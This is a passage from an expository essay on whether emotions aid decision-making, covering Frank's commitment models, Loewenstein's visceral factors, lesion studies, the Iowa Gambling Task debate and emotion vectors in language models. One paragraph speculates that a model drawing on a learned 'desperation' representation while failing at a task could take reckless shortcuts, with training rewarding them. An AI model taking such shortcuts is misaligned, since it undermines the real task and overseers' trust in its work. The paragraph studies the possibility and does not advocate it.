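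When both friends have such feelings, they earn 8 between them, compared with 4 if both cheat. Anger in the grabbing game does not raise the total, because the two players get $20 between them whether she shares or he accepts a grab. A successful threat only moves $10 from her to him. An emotion that makes threats credible may therefore help the person who has it while harming everyone he deals with.

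Guilt has a different drawback, which is that an honest person paired with a cheat gets 0, so honest people need a way to find one another. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush can embarrass a liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage where people have to trust each other.

Frank also worked out how many honest people a population could sustain. Call them cooperators, call the cheats defectors, and use the restaurant payoffs. Let h be the share of cooperators. A cooperator can pay 1 to inspect people, which shows her who is who, and then work only with other cooperators. Or she can save the money and take whoever comes along. Her average payoffs are:

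- with inspection: 4 − 1 = 3
- without inspection: 4 × h + 0 × (1 − h) = 4h

A cooperator inspects as long as 3 is more than 4h, where h is the cooperators' share of the population, so she inspects when that share is below 75%. Defectors can then work only with each other and earn 2. Cooperators earn 3, so their share grows.

Above 75%, inspecting lowers a cooperator's average payoff, so cooperators stop doing it and defectors can work with anyone. If h is the share of cooperators, a defector's average payoff becomes 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. This is 2 more than a cooperator's 4h, so the share of cooperators falls. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators and 25% defectors, whichever side it starts from. Both types average 3 there only if, one time in four, a defector meets a cooperator who isn't inspecting, since 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¾ = 3.

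The result depends heavily on the cost of inspection. The population settles at 87.5% cooperators if inspecting costs 0.5, and at 62.5% if it costs 1.5. Frank describes the limiting case in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*: if every defector were born with a letter D on his forehead, defectors would have to deal with their own kind and would die out. If inspection costs more than 2, cooperators who inspect earn less than defectors do among themselves, and the cooperators die out. *Explaining Tastes* gives a second example, in which mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection 4, a lone defector 8 and a lone cooperator 0. With inspection again costing 1, the population settles at five-sixths cooperators. If mutual defection pays 5.5 instead of 4, the cooperators die out.

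Frank's model also assumes that a single payment lets a cooperator check everyone. *Explaining Tastes* illustrates this with goggles that show the wearer who is who. If she instead has to pay 1 for each person she checks, and a share h of people are cooperators, she checks 1/h people on average before she finds one. Inspecting then leaves her with 4 − 1/h, which is never more than the 4h she would average without inspecting, so she never gains by it and the cooperators die out. At 0.5 per person, the population can settle at about 85% cooperators, but only if they start at more than 25%. Below that, they have to check too many people to find each other. A conscience is therefore harder to establish than Frank's model suggests, unless people can judge character at a glance or already know one another.

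Frank thinks that people who know each other well can judge each other's trustworthiness. In *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*, he asks readers to imagine they have lost an envelope of cash with their name and address on it, then asks whether they know anyone outside the family who would certainly return it. Most people say they do, and usually name an old friend, though they could never find out if the friend had kept such an envelope. Their confidence isn't evidence that they are right, and Frank's model works only if they are right fairly often, even about people who are trying to hide what they are like.

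### Holding out against one's own temptation

In Frank's theory, emotions help people by changing what others do. They also help people commit to their own plans, which can be difficult, and this works even if nobody else notices the emotion.

Suppose the cook can cheat and gain 10 today, but will lose 15 later, when her partner finds out and leaves. Cheating would leave her 5 worse off overall. But she is impatient and gives future gains and losses only half their weight. Today she compares a gain of 10 with a loss that feels like 7.5, so she cheats.

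A week earlier, both the gain and the loss were still in the future, so she gave each half weight, compared a gain of 5 with a loss of 7.5, and sincerely resolved to be honest. But when the moment comes, the gain doubles in weight to 10, while the loss stays at 7.5.

If the cook feels guilty as soon as she cheats, and the guilt lowers her payoff by 4, cheating is worth 10 − 4 − 7.5 = −1.5, so she stays honest. Any guilt above 2.5 would be enough. Ridley describes this effect as bringing distant losses forward to the present. Guilt has this effect even if nobody else can see it, so hidden affect could also steady an agent's behaviour.

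How well guilt works depends on how closely it follows the later cost. The cook ignores half of that cost, so the ideal guilt would equal the ignored half, which is 7.5 here. If she always feels a guilt of 4, it is the right amount only when the later cost is 8. When the cost is higher, she will still give in to some temptations she should resist, and when it is lower, she will pass up some things worth doing.

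Giving the future its full weight would be simpler than adding guilt to check impatience. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, reports Frank's answer that evolution builds on what is already there. Impatience may have served our ancestors well in most matters, and guilt then arose as a check on it in dealings with other people. That is a reason to expect guilt in an evolved creature, but not to build it into an agent whose designer can set the weight on the future directly. Collins also thinks Frank underrates calculation, since people often behave well because they expect others to find out if they don't.

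An external device can serve the same purpose. Fessler and Quintelier give the example of retirement accounts with heavy penalties for early withdrawal. They call this objective commitment, because the penalty for giving up is external, and contrast it with subjective commitment, where the only penalty is how the person feels. Such accounts are useful because no single withdrawal seems to matter much. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* compares these cases to a prisoner's dilemma within one person over time, in which she fails to do her part each time because a single contribution looks trivial.

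Anger, too, can guide people's choices when those choices don't affect anyone else. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) reports experiments in which one person proposed how to split some money and another could reject the offer. In the usual form of the game, rejection leaves both with nothing, and 60–70% of people rejected unfair offers. In another form, the proposer kept her share whatever happened, and 30–40% still rejected unfair offers, although this cost only themselves money. The rate was similar when the proposer wouldn't learn of the rejection.

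These people gave up money without punishing anyone or sending any message. The study presents this as support for the view that emotion is a commitment device, since a disposition that switched off whenever it was useless would not commit anyone. The result shows that many people don't recalculate before they reject. But it can't show that the disposition is beneficial overall, and someone who thinks anger is simply a bias would have predicted much the same result.

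### How a costly emotion could spread

Fessler and Quintelier don't call emotions commitment devices. They reserve the term for actions a person takes to keep a commitment, such as an alcoholic pinning his demotion letter to the drinks cabinet. They argue that calling anger a device splits the person into one part that plans and another that feels. They have a point about the word, since nobody decides in advance to get angry. But a disposition can commit a person to a course of action even if he never chose it, provided something else explains why he has it.

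Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari offered an explanation of this sort in 1992, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. It assumes that people choose whatever best suits their preferences, including any taste for revenge or dislike of guilt. Preferences become more common when the choices they lead to bring better material results, such as more money, food or children. The pleasure of revenge affects what an angry person does, but it isn't counted among those results.

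Suppose some second players in the grabbing game are calm, while others have hot tempers and expect people to share with them, and first players can tell which is which. First players grab from the calm ones, who accept and get $3, but share with the hot-tempered ones, who get $13 and never have to punish anyone. If the dispositions that earn more money spread, hot tempers will replace calm ones, even though every player is making the best choice given his or her own preferences.

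The outcome is less certain if first players can also choose their partners. They get $17 from a calm partner and $7 from a hot-tempered one, so they will avoid hot-tempered players if they can. But a hot-tempered player earns $13 a game and a calm one $3, so he still does better overall if he gets more than about 23% as many games. Guilt attracts partners instead, because everyone wants an honest one.

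Emotions can make threats and promises credible more easily when others can see them, but some models don't require this. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, proved that a taste for punishing unfair offers can evolve even among anonymous players. Herold (2010), in *Carrot or Stick*, found that tastes for rewarding and for punishing can both survive even when others can't see them, if people interact in separate groups. In his model, a taste for rewarding kindness survives only alongside selfishness, much like the cooperators in Frank's population, while a taste for punishing either dies out or spreads to everyone.

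A further difficulty is that a player could do all this without any taste for revenge. He could follow the fixed rule "punish grabs" and get his $13. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that models of this kind can stop favouring concern for others once players may use any strategy they like. It proposes fixing this by bringing back the limits on computing. In a single game, a fixed rule is the simplest strategy and wins. Across many different games, an agent needs a separate rule for each. If the burden of storing those rules is large enough, the agent does better with a general concern for how others fare, from which it can work out what to do in each case. For example, a cook who deals with partners, suppliers, landlords and guests would need a long list of rules to replace a single disposition to feel guilty.

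## The case that affect is bias, redundancy or a by-product

A general disposition to feel guilty spares the cook a long list of rules, but it also operates in cases that a good rule would exclude. She may accept a supplier's poor offer because she still feels bad about something she said to her sister. Some sceptics take cases like this to show that affect mostly causes errors. Others grant that it carries useful information but think ordinary value estimates could carry the same information. Still others think affect is a by-product of something else, so finding it in an agent is no sign that it helps the agent choose.

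### The bias argument

The first objection has three premises:

1. Moods, emotions and bodily drives change what people choose.
2. These states often come from something unrelated to the options, or are much stronger than the stakes justify.
3. When that happens, people choose worse by their own standards.

It follows that people would often choose better without such states.

Plenty of evidence supports the first two premises. *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham's review of experiments from several fields, cites studies in which stock markets did better than average on sunny days and worse on rainy ones. A plausible explanation is that investors mistook a good mood for a good feeling about shares.

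Different emotions can also carry over in different ways. The psychologists Lerner and Keltner proposed in 2000 that an emotion leads people to interpret new events the way they interpreted the event that caused it. Fear involves a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, whereas anger involves a sense of certainty and control. Both are unpleasant, so they should have similar effects if only valence mattered. But in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people judged them optimistically and preferred risky ones.

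Three of their four studies compared people who were fearful or angry by temperament, and only the fourth induced the emotions. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated only the first three, with 780 Americans. They confirmed the pattern for people's general optimism about risks, but not for their choices between safe and risky options. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes a different experiment, by Kugler, Connolly and Ordonez, in which people gambled more after being made angry than after being made afraid.

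Even a well-supported effect on choice would not establish the third premise. Lerner and Keltner tested risk preference with a well-known choice between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Both options save 200 lives on average, so an angry person who gambles and a frightened person who doesn't choose equally well by that measure.

### When a drive takes over

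Strong drives are better evidence that affect does harm. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, cravings, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. He argues that people give too much weight to visceral factors they feel now, and too little to those they will feel later, felt in the past, or see in others.

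The cook in the earlier example gave every future gain and loss half weight, but the impatience Loewenstein describes is narrower. A hungry person becomes short-sighted about food, but would probably make the same choices as anyone else between money today and money next week. This explains why a bakery gains by venting its smells into a shopping mall, even though the smell doesn't make the biscuits available any sooner. It also fits Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. They found waiting harder when they could see either treat, but a photograph of the treats helped them wait.

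Loewenstein thinks the harm depends on how strong the state is. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early. A sleepier one stays in bed when she had meant to get up, and an exhausted one may fall asleep at the wheel. Mild fear leads to precautions, but extreme fear can leave a person unable to move. He accepts that visceral factors are "generally adaptive", and points to children born unable to feel pain, whose parents have to watch them constantly.

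One of his examples shows that too little affect can also mislead people. A 1984 study asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth, and most said they would rather do without it. Most, including women who had given birth before, changed their minds, but only once labour began and they were in pain. If people underestimate pain they aren't feeling, the earlier, calm decision may have been the worse one.

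### Patients who took the better bet

A more direct test compares ordinary people with people whose emotional reactions are impaired. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, did this with a gamble that most people undervalue. The idea came partly from a story told by Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, about a patient with vmPFC damage who drove across an icy patch. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but the patient remembered not to brake and drove on calmly.

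Each participant began with $20 in play money, which they could exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds, they could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails returned $2.50, so an investment was worth

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money. Someone who invested every time would expect to finish with $25, and had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

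The researchers tested 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps with the vmPFC), four to the right insular or somatosensory cortex, and three to the amygdala. All 15 had done poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task. The comparison groups were 19 people without brain damage and seven patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of rounds in which each group invested, using an average gain of 25 cents per investment.

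| | Damage to emotion-related areas | No damage | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final sum | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Expected sum at that rate of investing | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |

The patients with damage to emotion-related areas made better choices than either comparison group, though luck increased their lead. They finished $2.90 ahead of the people without brain damage, but their choices were worth only about $1.31 more on average. Bad luck left the patients with damage elsewhere nearly $3 below what their choices would have earned on average.

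All three groups invested in most rounds at first, but the two comparison groups grew more cautious, especially after losses. With a fair coin this is a mistake, because a loss doesn't affect the next toss. Shiv and colleagues conclude that the comparison groups were reacting emotionally to earlier results. But they didn't measure anyone's feelings during the game. The damage may instead have made the patients less responsive to results of any kind, and this game rewarded anyone who kept investing, for whatever reason.

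### Judging a reaction by all the cases it meets

The reply to the bias argument is that a heuristic should be judged over all the situations in which an agent uses it. Suppose the coin came up tails only 30% of the time, so that a $1 investment returned 75 cents on average. If everyone invested as often as they did in the experiment, the patients with damage to emotion-related areas would expect to finish with about $15.82 and the people without brain damage with about $17.12. The patients' expected advantage of $1.31 would become a disadvantage of the same size. An agent that met both coins equally often would do about as well with either group's strategy. Caution would probably do slightly better, because the worse coin would produce more losses and cautious players invest less after losing.

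Someone who knows the odds can do better than both groups by always investing with the first coin and never with the second, for an expected finish of $25 and $20 respectively. When the odds are known and the arithmetic is this simple, caution after a loss can't improve on the best program that lacks affect. But a loss is evidence about the coin if the odds are unknown, and becoming more cautious is a crude way of learning from it.

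Shiv and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their participants knew the odds. Earlier experiments, which hid the odds, seemed to show that emotion helps, though critics dispute this. A game with known odds also resembles few of the decisions that matter most to these patients. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Shiv stressed that emotions are not bad overall and that people with such damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

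Incidental affect is harder to defend than caution after a loss, since it isn't a response to the options. But it doesn't always make thinking worse. Pham reviews experiments in which mildly sad people relied less on stereotypes and judged correlations in scatter plots more accurately, perhaps because a low mood signals that something is wrong and needs care. Anger tended to increase reliance on stereotypes. The bias argument is therefore strongest where the agent knows the odds, or where a state is intense or unrelated to the decision. A designer who accepted this argument could try to keep a state from carrying over between tasks without removing the state.

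### The redundancy argument

The second objection doesn't depend on affect doing any harm. Suppose a programmer's unease rises as her repair becomes less likely to work. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. The unease improves her decision only by carrying information about how good it would be to persist or switch.
2. An agent could store that information as a value estimate for each option.
3. By comparing the estimates, the agent would make the same decision without the unease.

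"Affect" would then be just another name for some of the agent's value estimates.

*Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021), a commentary on the social theorist Jon Elster, offers some support for the first premise. It describes emotions as changing how actions are rewarded, and points out that an agent must be able to compare any action with any alternative. Anger and hunger must therefore affect choice through a common measure, and a sceptic will say that this measure is value.

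Loewenstein, like Williams, distinguishes a passing state, such as hunger, from stored information, such as a taste for barbecued chicken. Hunger also changes the value of many things at once. He writes the value of a good as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount consumed, a is the current level of a visceral factor such as hunger, and t is the delay.

An agent could do without an affect-like state if it stored a separate value for every good at every combination of drive levels. With 50 goods and three drives, each with ten levels, that would take 50 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 50,000 values. If the drives' effects simply add up, an agent could make the same choices by storing one basic value for each good, the current level of each drive, and a number for how strongly each drive affects each good. That takes 50 + 3 + 150 = 203 numbers, which leaves far less to store and learn, but the three current levels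 are themselves affect-like states.

A shared signal can also change more than the values of the options. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, on the site of their Center for Evolutionary Psychology, describe the mind as "a crowded zoo" of specialised programs and emotion as a way of coordinating them. A person who hears an intruder needs to listen harder, stop unrelated planning, and get ready to run. These changes have to happen together, and a value estimate for running away would not by itself make the person listen harder or stop planning other things.

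Learning is another example. Let α be the share of its error that a Q-learning agent corrects at each step. If the surroundings suddenly change, the share of the resulting error that remains after n corrections, leaving aside random variation, is

(1 − α)ⁿ

After ten corrections, an agent with a learning rate α of 0.1 still has 35% of its original error, while one with α = 0.5 has 0.1%. But in stable surroundings the faster learner keeps adjusting to random fluctuations, and the variance of its estimates is about six times as high. An agent would do better to learn slowly most of the time and speed up when results become unexpectedly bad. A single signal could raise α for every estimate, including those for options the agent hasn't tried since the change.

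A sceptic can correctly answer that this signal is also only a number, perhaps a running average of recent surprises, and that a programmer could add it without mentioning emotion. The number is still an affect-like state, by the definition used here, if it marks the situation as bad and changes the agent's choices. The redundancy argument is convincing against the view that affect carries information no number could hold, but it doesn't show that an agent would do as well with separate value estimates and no shared signal.

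### Telling a shared signal from a stored value

An experiment can test whether an affect-like state is a value attached to one option or a shared signal. The experimenter changes the state while keeping what the agent knows about its options the same. A value attached to one option should change only choices involving that option, whereas a shared signal should shift attention, speed, effort and learning together, even on unrelated tasks, and these should return to normal as the state fades. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* calls for much the same evidence from language models.

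A programmer who learns that one software library is unreliable will avoid that library. If she becomes anxious instead, her behavior should change more broadly. In experiments that Pham reviews, anxiety did more than lower the value of one option. Anxious people scanned their options more haphazardly, were more likely to choose before considering all of them, and took longer to check logical inferences.

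The effects of weather on investors also suggest a shared signal, because sunshine should not raise a stored value for a company's shares. The bias and redundancy arguments therefore conflict. A bad night's sleep can distort a decision about software only if the two share some internal state, so each further example of incidental bias makes it harder to treat affect as a set of separate value estimates.

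Affect also responds to probability differently from an expected value, which should rise in proportion to the probability. People in one experiment would pay much more to avoid a high chance of losing $20 than a low chance, but they would not pay much more to avoid a high chance of an electric shock than a low chance. Pham suggests that feelings respond to a concrete image of the outcome, which leaves out how likely it is. This is evidence that affect differs from a calculated value, but the difference here makes it a worse guide.

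### The by-product argument and Elster's doubts

A state can be distinct from a value estimate and affect behaviour without having any purpose. Elster has long objected to explaining something by its benefits unless there is a mechanism through which those benefits help produce or sustain it. Anger may deter thieves, but unless this helped anger to spread or persist, it doesn't explain why people get angry. The evolutionary models of revenge and guilt describe such a mechanism and show that it could have worked, but not that it did.

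Elster also thinks defenders of emotion often compare it with a caricature of reason. A rational person will use a simple rule, or toss a coin, when further thought isn't worth the time, much like a program that follows Simon's stopping rules.

It is also unclear what would have this purpose. According to *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion*, Elster looks for features that define emotions and finds none that hold strictly. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Nesse argues that researchers go wrong when they picture emotions as parts of a designed machine, each with its own function, because evolved systems aren't organised that way. Pham objects that Elster's 1999 treatise on emotion and rationality is bound to exaggerate the effects of emotion in general, because it concentrates on intense emotions like those classical writers described.

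These doubts count against claims about why emotions exist, but they don't settle whether emotions are useful. The sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood, yet doctors use it to diagnose disease. Similarly, anger might help those who feel it today, whatever reason it spread for, and even if it spread for no reason.

### Emotions learned from text

The by-product argument holds that a language model may represent emotions only because it learned to predict human writing. People often write about emotions, and to predict what they write, a model has to distinguish an angry character from a calm one. It will therefore represent anger whether or not anger affects its own decisions. Finding a direction for anger in the model's activations is not by itself evidence that the model uses anger to make decisions, or that using it improves them.

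This is correct but incomplete, because a model may put a representation it learned from text to other uses. Suppose "desperate" characters in stories often take reckless shortcuts. A model that uses its representation of desperation when it is failing at a task might then become more likely to take such shortcuts itself. Later training on real tasks could strengthen that link if shortcuts earned rewards, or weaken it if they didn't.

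Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that representations of emotion can change a model's choices. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. When it could reason before answering, it usually gambled only if the gamble was worth more on average. When the prompt described fear, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt described anger, it gambled more, even when the sure sum was worth more. Adding an emotion vector to its activations had smaller effects in the same directions, and the model still took expected value into account.

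The prompt may only have led the model to role-play. In the paper's example, the model works out that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. The vectors are better evidence that a representation of emotion can alter choice, since they don't work by telling the model how to behave. But they don't show whether the model uses such states when nobody is steering it.

Both methods also slightly reduced how often the model's choices obeyed basic rules of consistency, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. But affect had little chance to help in these gambles, because the model knew the odds, as Shiv's participants did, and was already comparing expected values well.

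## Do bodily signals guide human choice before knowledge does?

Affect is more likely to help when people have to learn the odds from experience. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the main test of Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, players draw cards from four decks and have to find out by playing which decks make money.

Arguments about the game often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that bodily signals, such as sweating palms or a tight stomach, help people choose. The second is that the signal that guides choice precedes conscious knowledge, so people choose well before they can say which option is better. The third is that good choice depends on the vmPFC to value the options. Each could be true without the others. For example, the brain might value options unconsciously without help from the body, or a bodily signal might help someone act on what she already knows.

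### Four decks of cards

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the game to reproduce in the laboratory the bad decisions that vmPFC patients make in daily life. A player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and tries to make as much as she can, taking one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but she doesn't know that in advance.

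*Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs card by card. The table totals the first ten cards of each deck. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the net result per card, calculated from the same figures.

| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net per ten cards | Variation per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 | $135 |
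| B | $100 | $1,250 once | 1,000 − 1,250 = −$250 | $375 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | 500 − 250 = +$250 | $25 |
| D | $50 | $250 once | 500 − 250 = +$250 | $75 |

Over 100 cards, a player who drew only from decks C and D would on average gain $2,500 (100 × $25), one who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500, and one who chose at random would break even.

The order of the cards matters too. After eight cards, deck B has paid $800 and deck D only $400. The ninth card of deck B pays another $100 but also costs $1,250, leaving the player $350 down on that deck. Deck A is ahead of deck C for four cards and behind from the fifth. A player who starts with A and B is therefore following the evidence, and she has to change her mind to do well.

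### Sweat before a risky card

Bechara and colleagues gave the game to 44 healthy people, six patients with vmPFC damage, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The patients with damage elsewhere did just as well. Those with vmPFC damage kept going back to A and B, avoiding a deck for only a few cards after a heavy loss. Elliot, the former accountant, played four times over about seven months without improving, whereas healthy people who repeated the game got better at it.

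The researchers chose these patients because they had both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. The result therefore shows that the game detects their poor decision-making, but not how common it is among people with vmPFC damage.

The Iowa group then looked for the markers themselves. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, and damp skin conducts electricity better, so electrodes on the skin can pick up a reaction that the person may not notice. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports these measurements for seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy players. Both groups reacted after winning or losing. After a while, the healthy players also began to react before they took a card, and more strongly when it came from a risky deck, but the patients never reacted in advance.

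The group's best-known experiment added questions about what players knew. Ten healthy people and six vmPFC patients played while the researchers measured their skin conductance. The researchers stopped them after 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask what was going on. On average, healthy players had no idea until about card 50, when they began to voice a hunch that A and B were riskier. At about card 80 they could explain why. But while they still said they knew nothing, their skin had begun to react before risky choices and they had begun to prefer the better decks. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) concludes that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does".

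Two further results seemed to show that knowledge was neither necessary nor sufficient for playing well. Three of the ten healthy players played well even though they could never explain the game, while three of the six patients explained it but kept choosing from the bad decks.

### What the players knew

The Iowa group had asked players to tell them all they knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions miss much of what players know, because a player may not mention a tentative idea. They asked 20 students more detailed questions. Each student rated every deck and named the one she would choose if she had to keep drawing from it. She also estimated what each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the penalties were. Another 20 students answered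 the Iowa group's original questions as they played.

The estimates reveal what a student's knowledge implies, even if she has never done the sum. If she says that deck B pays $100 and that one card in ten costs $1,250, she implies a net result per card of

100 − (1/10) × 1,250 = −$25

Maia and McClelland counted a student as knowing what to do if her answers favoured one of the two decks that had given her the best results so far. This is a fairer standard than the Iowa group's, which counted decks A and B as bad choices even while they were giving better results than the others.

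At every interruption, most students favoured one of their better decks on every measure. They also named a better deck more reliably than they chose one. When they chose well, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Excluding a few early choices that were probably luck, only two students ever chose well without such figures. One played at random for most of the game, and the other explained her preference in words. The students who answered the original questions reproduced the Iowa group's main results, so the difference was probably due to the questions rather than the students.

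The detailed questions may have taught the students what to look for. Those who answered them took an average of 63.6 cards from the good decks, compared with 58.6 for the others. Chance could easily produce that gap, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect. Chiu and colleagues think the questions did alert students to deck B. But the questions can't explain the answers students gave after the first 20 cards, because that was the first time they had seen them.

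Maia and McClelland didn't claim to have ruled out unconscious influences, since a person can know which deck is better and still choose it for some other reason. They also accept that people in other experiments do better than those people can explain, but point out that this needn't involve the body. For example, small changes to the connections in an artificial neural network can improve its performance without any emotion.

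In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, objecting that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and hadn't measured skin conductance. They also denied that unconsciousness was central to their theory. Their main claim was that an emotional signal helps people decide, whether or not they are aware of it and whatever else they know. They saw some support for this in the students' answers. If healthy people can know the better deck and not choose it, they argued, something must come between knowledge and action, and they proposed that this was emotion. Maia and McClelland had a simpler explanation, that a student who knows which deck looks best may still try the others to learn more about them.

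The complaint about skin conductance is partly justified. The skin reactions began somewhere between the tenth card and the fiftieth, and Maia and McClelland first asked their questions after the twentieth, so the reactions could have come a few cards before knowledge did. But Dunn and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare the timing of skin reactions in one laboratory with answers to different questions in another. To find out whether the reactions or the knowledge came first, researchers need to measure skin conductance and ask the detailed questions in the same players, starting within the first few cards.

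Dunn and colleagues also call the reply a retreat. In 1999, members of the Iowa group had presented the early skin reactions as evidence of "a non-conscious signalling process". If the theory is only that emotion assists thought, Maia and McClelland's results don't contradict it, but it is hard to distinguish from other theories. Even the original evidence for the bolder claim, that bodily signals guide choice before knowledge does, was weak. Healthy players' preference for the good decks before they voiced any hunch was too small to be statistically significant. The game therefore gives little reason to believe that people choose well before they know which decks are better.

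Healthy players don't choose very well either. Chiu and colleagues counted the cards taken from each deck in Maia and McClelland's data. The students who answered the Iowa group's questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B, which loses money overall, and 28 from deck D, which makes money, but only 14 from deck A. They took 58.6 cards from the good decks and 41.4 from the bad ones, so they could expect to gain about (58.6 − 41.4) × $25 = $430, compared with $2,500 if they had chosen only good decks. Chiu and colleagues conclude that people mostly avoid decks that penalise them often, and note that 58 of the 86 studies in an earlier review fit this pattern. An emotional signal that reacts to the number of losses rather than their size would produce the same mistake, but so would keeping a rough count of losses.

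### What the skin reaction could mean

An early reaction helps the player only if it distinguishes good decks from bad ones. In the original game, the bad decks also have the most variable results, varying by $135 and $375 per card, compared with $25 and $75 for the good decks. Tomb and colleagues (2002), whose experiment Dunn and colleagues review, removed this overlap by giving the good decks the larger wins and penalties. Players still came to prefer the good decks, but their skin now reacted more strongly before they chose from the good decks. The reaction seems to depend on the size of the wins and penalties, not on whether the deck makes money overall.

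Damasio and his colleagues answered that markers can be positive as well as negative, so a good deck may also produce a strong reaction. That is possible, but then the player needs another signal to decide whether to take the card, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not found one. Skin conductance measures arousal better than valence. A burst of arousal couldn't show a player which deck to pick, but it might prompt her to choose carefully, which would fit Linquist and Bartol's suggestion that markers alert people to decisions.

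The reaction may also not come before the decision. Researchers usually add up the skin's activity over the five seconds before a player takes a card, and she may have already decided by then. In monkeys playing a simpler game, the reaction came after the decision, while they waited for the reward. Researchers also assign each reaction to the deck the player finally chooses, which may not be the deck that caused it. If sweating at the thought of deck B leads her to take a card from D instead, they record a strong reaction to D.

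Studies of healthy players differ on which reactions matter. In a Japanese study of 40 students, those who reacted more to the results of their choices learned faster, while reactions before a choice were unrelated to how often they took risks. In a study of 96 students playing a variant of the game, reactions before a choice were associated with good play, but only the best third of players reacted more strongly to the bad decks. The middle third learned to choose well without this difference, so people can apparently manage without it, though the study measured only skin conductance and heart rate and could have missed other signals.

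*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from 20 studies with 1,364 healthy people and found small effects. Across 15 of the studies, players with stronger reactions before choosing tended to do better (r = 0.22). Across the eight that compared the decks, reactions were slightly stronger before bad decks than before good ones (r = 0.10). These correlations amount to about 5% and 1% of shared variation. Both may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and Simonovic and colleagues think this probably happened here. Half of the 20 studies changed the game or didn't describe their procedure fully.

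The larger correlation may not be about markers at all. Suppose that an attentive player has an average skin reaction of 0.6 units and takes 70 good cards, while a bored player averages 0.2 units and takes 50. Comparing the two, stronger reactions go with better play. Yet each player's skin may react equally before every deck, in which case it can't have steered any of their choices. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that many studies have made this mistake by reducing 100 reactions to one average per person. They propose to predict each choice separately:

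log odds of a risky card = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × (player's average reaction) + b₃ × (this reaction − player's average)

Here time is the number of cards the player has already taken. A nonzero b₂ could mean only that people who pay attention play differently. Damasio's theory is about b₃, which measures whether an unusually strong reaction makes a player more or less likely to take the risky card that follows.

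### Playing with less feedback from the body

All these studies measure bodily reactions without changing them, so they can't show that the reactions cause good choices. People whose brains receive less information from their bodies offer a better test, because they should do badly at the game if bodily signals guide choice.

Bodily signals mostly don't guide human choice before knowledge does. Dunn and colleagues describe six patients with pure autonomic failure, a nerve disease that had stopped their bodies from producing automatic changes in sweating, heart rate and the gut. These patients chose from the good decks more often than healthy players did. Patients with spinal injuries low in the neck, which block much of the sensation from the body, did as well as anyone else. However, 20 patients with peripheral neuropathy, which also reduces signals from the body, did slightly worse than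 healthy people, though that study had appeared only in conference abstracts. Researchers have also stimulated the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain, in patients with epilepsy implants. The patients improved more during the game with stimulation than without it, but did no better overall.

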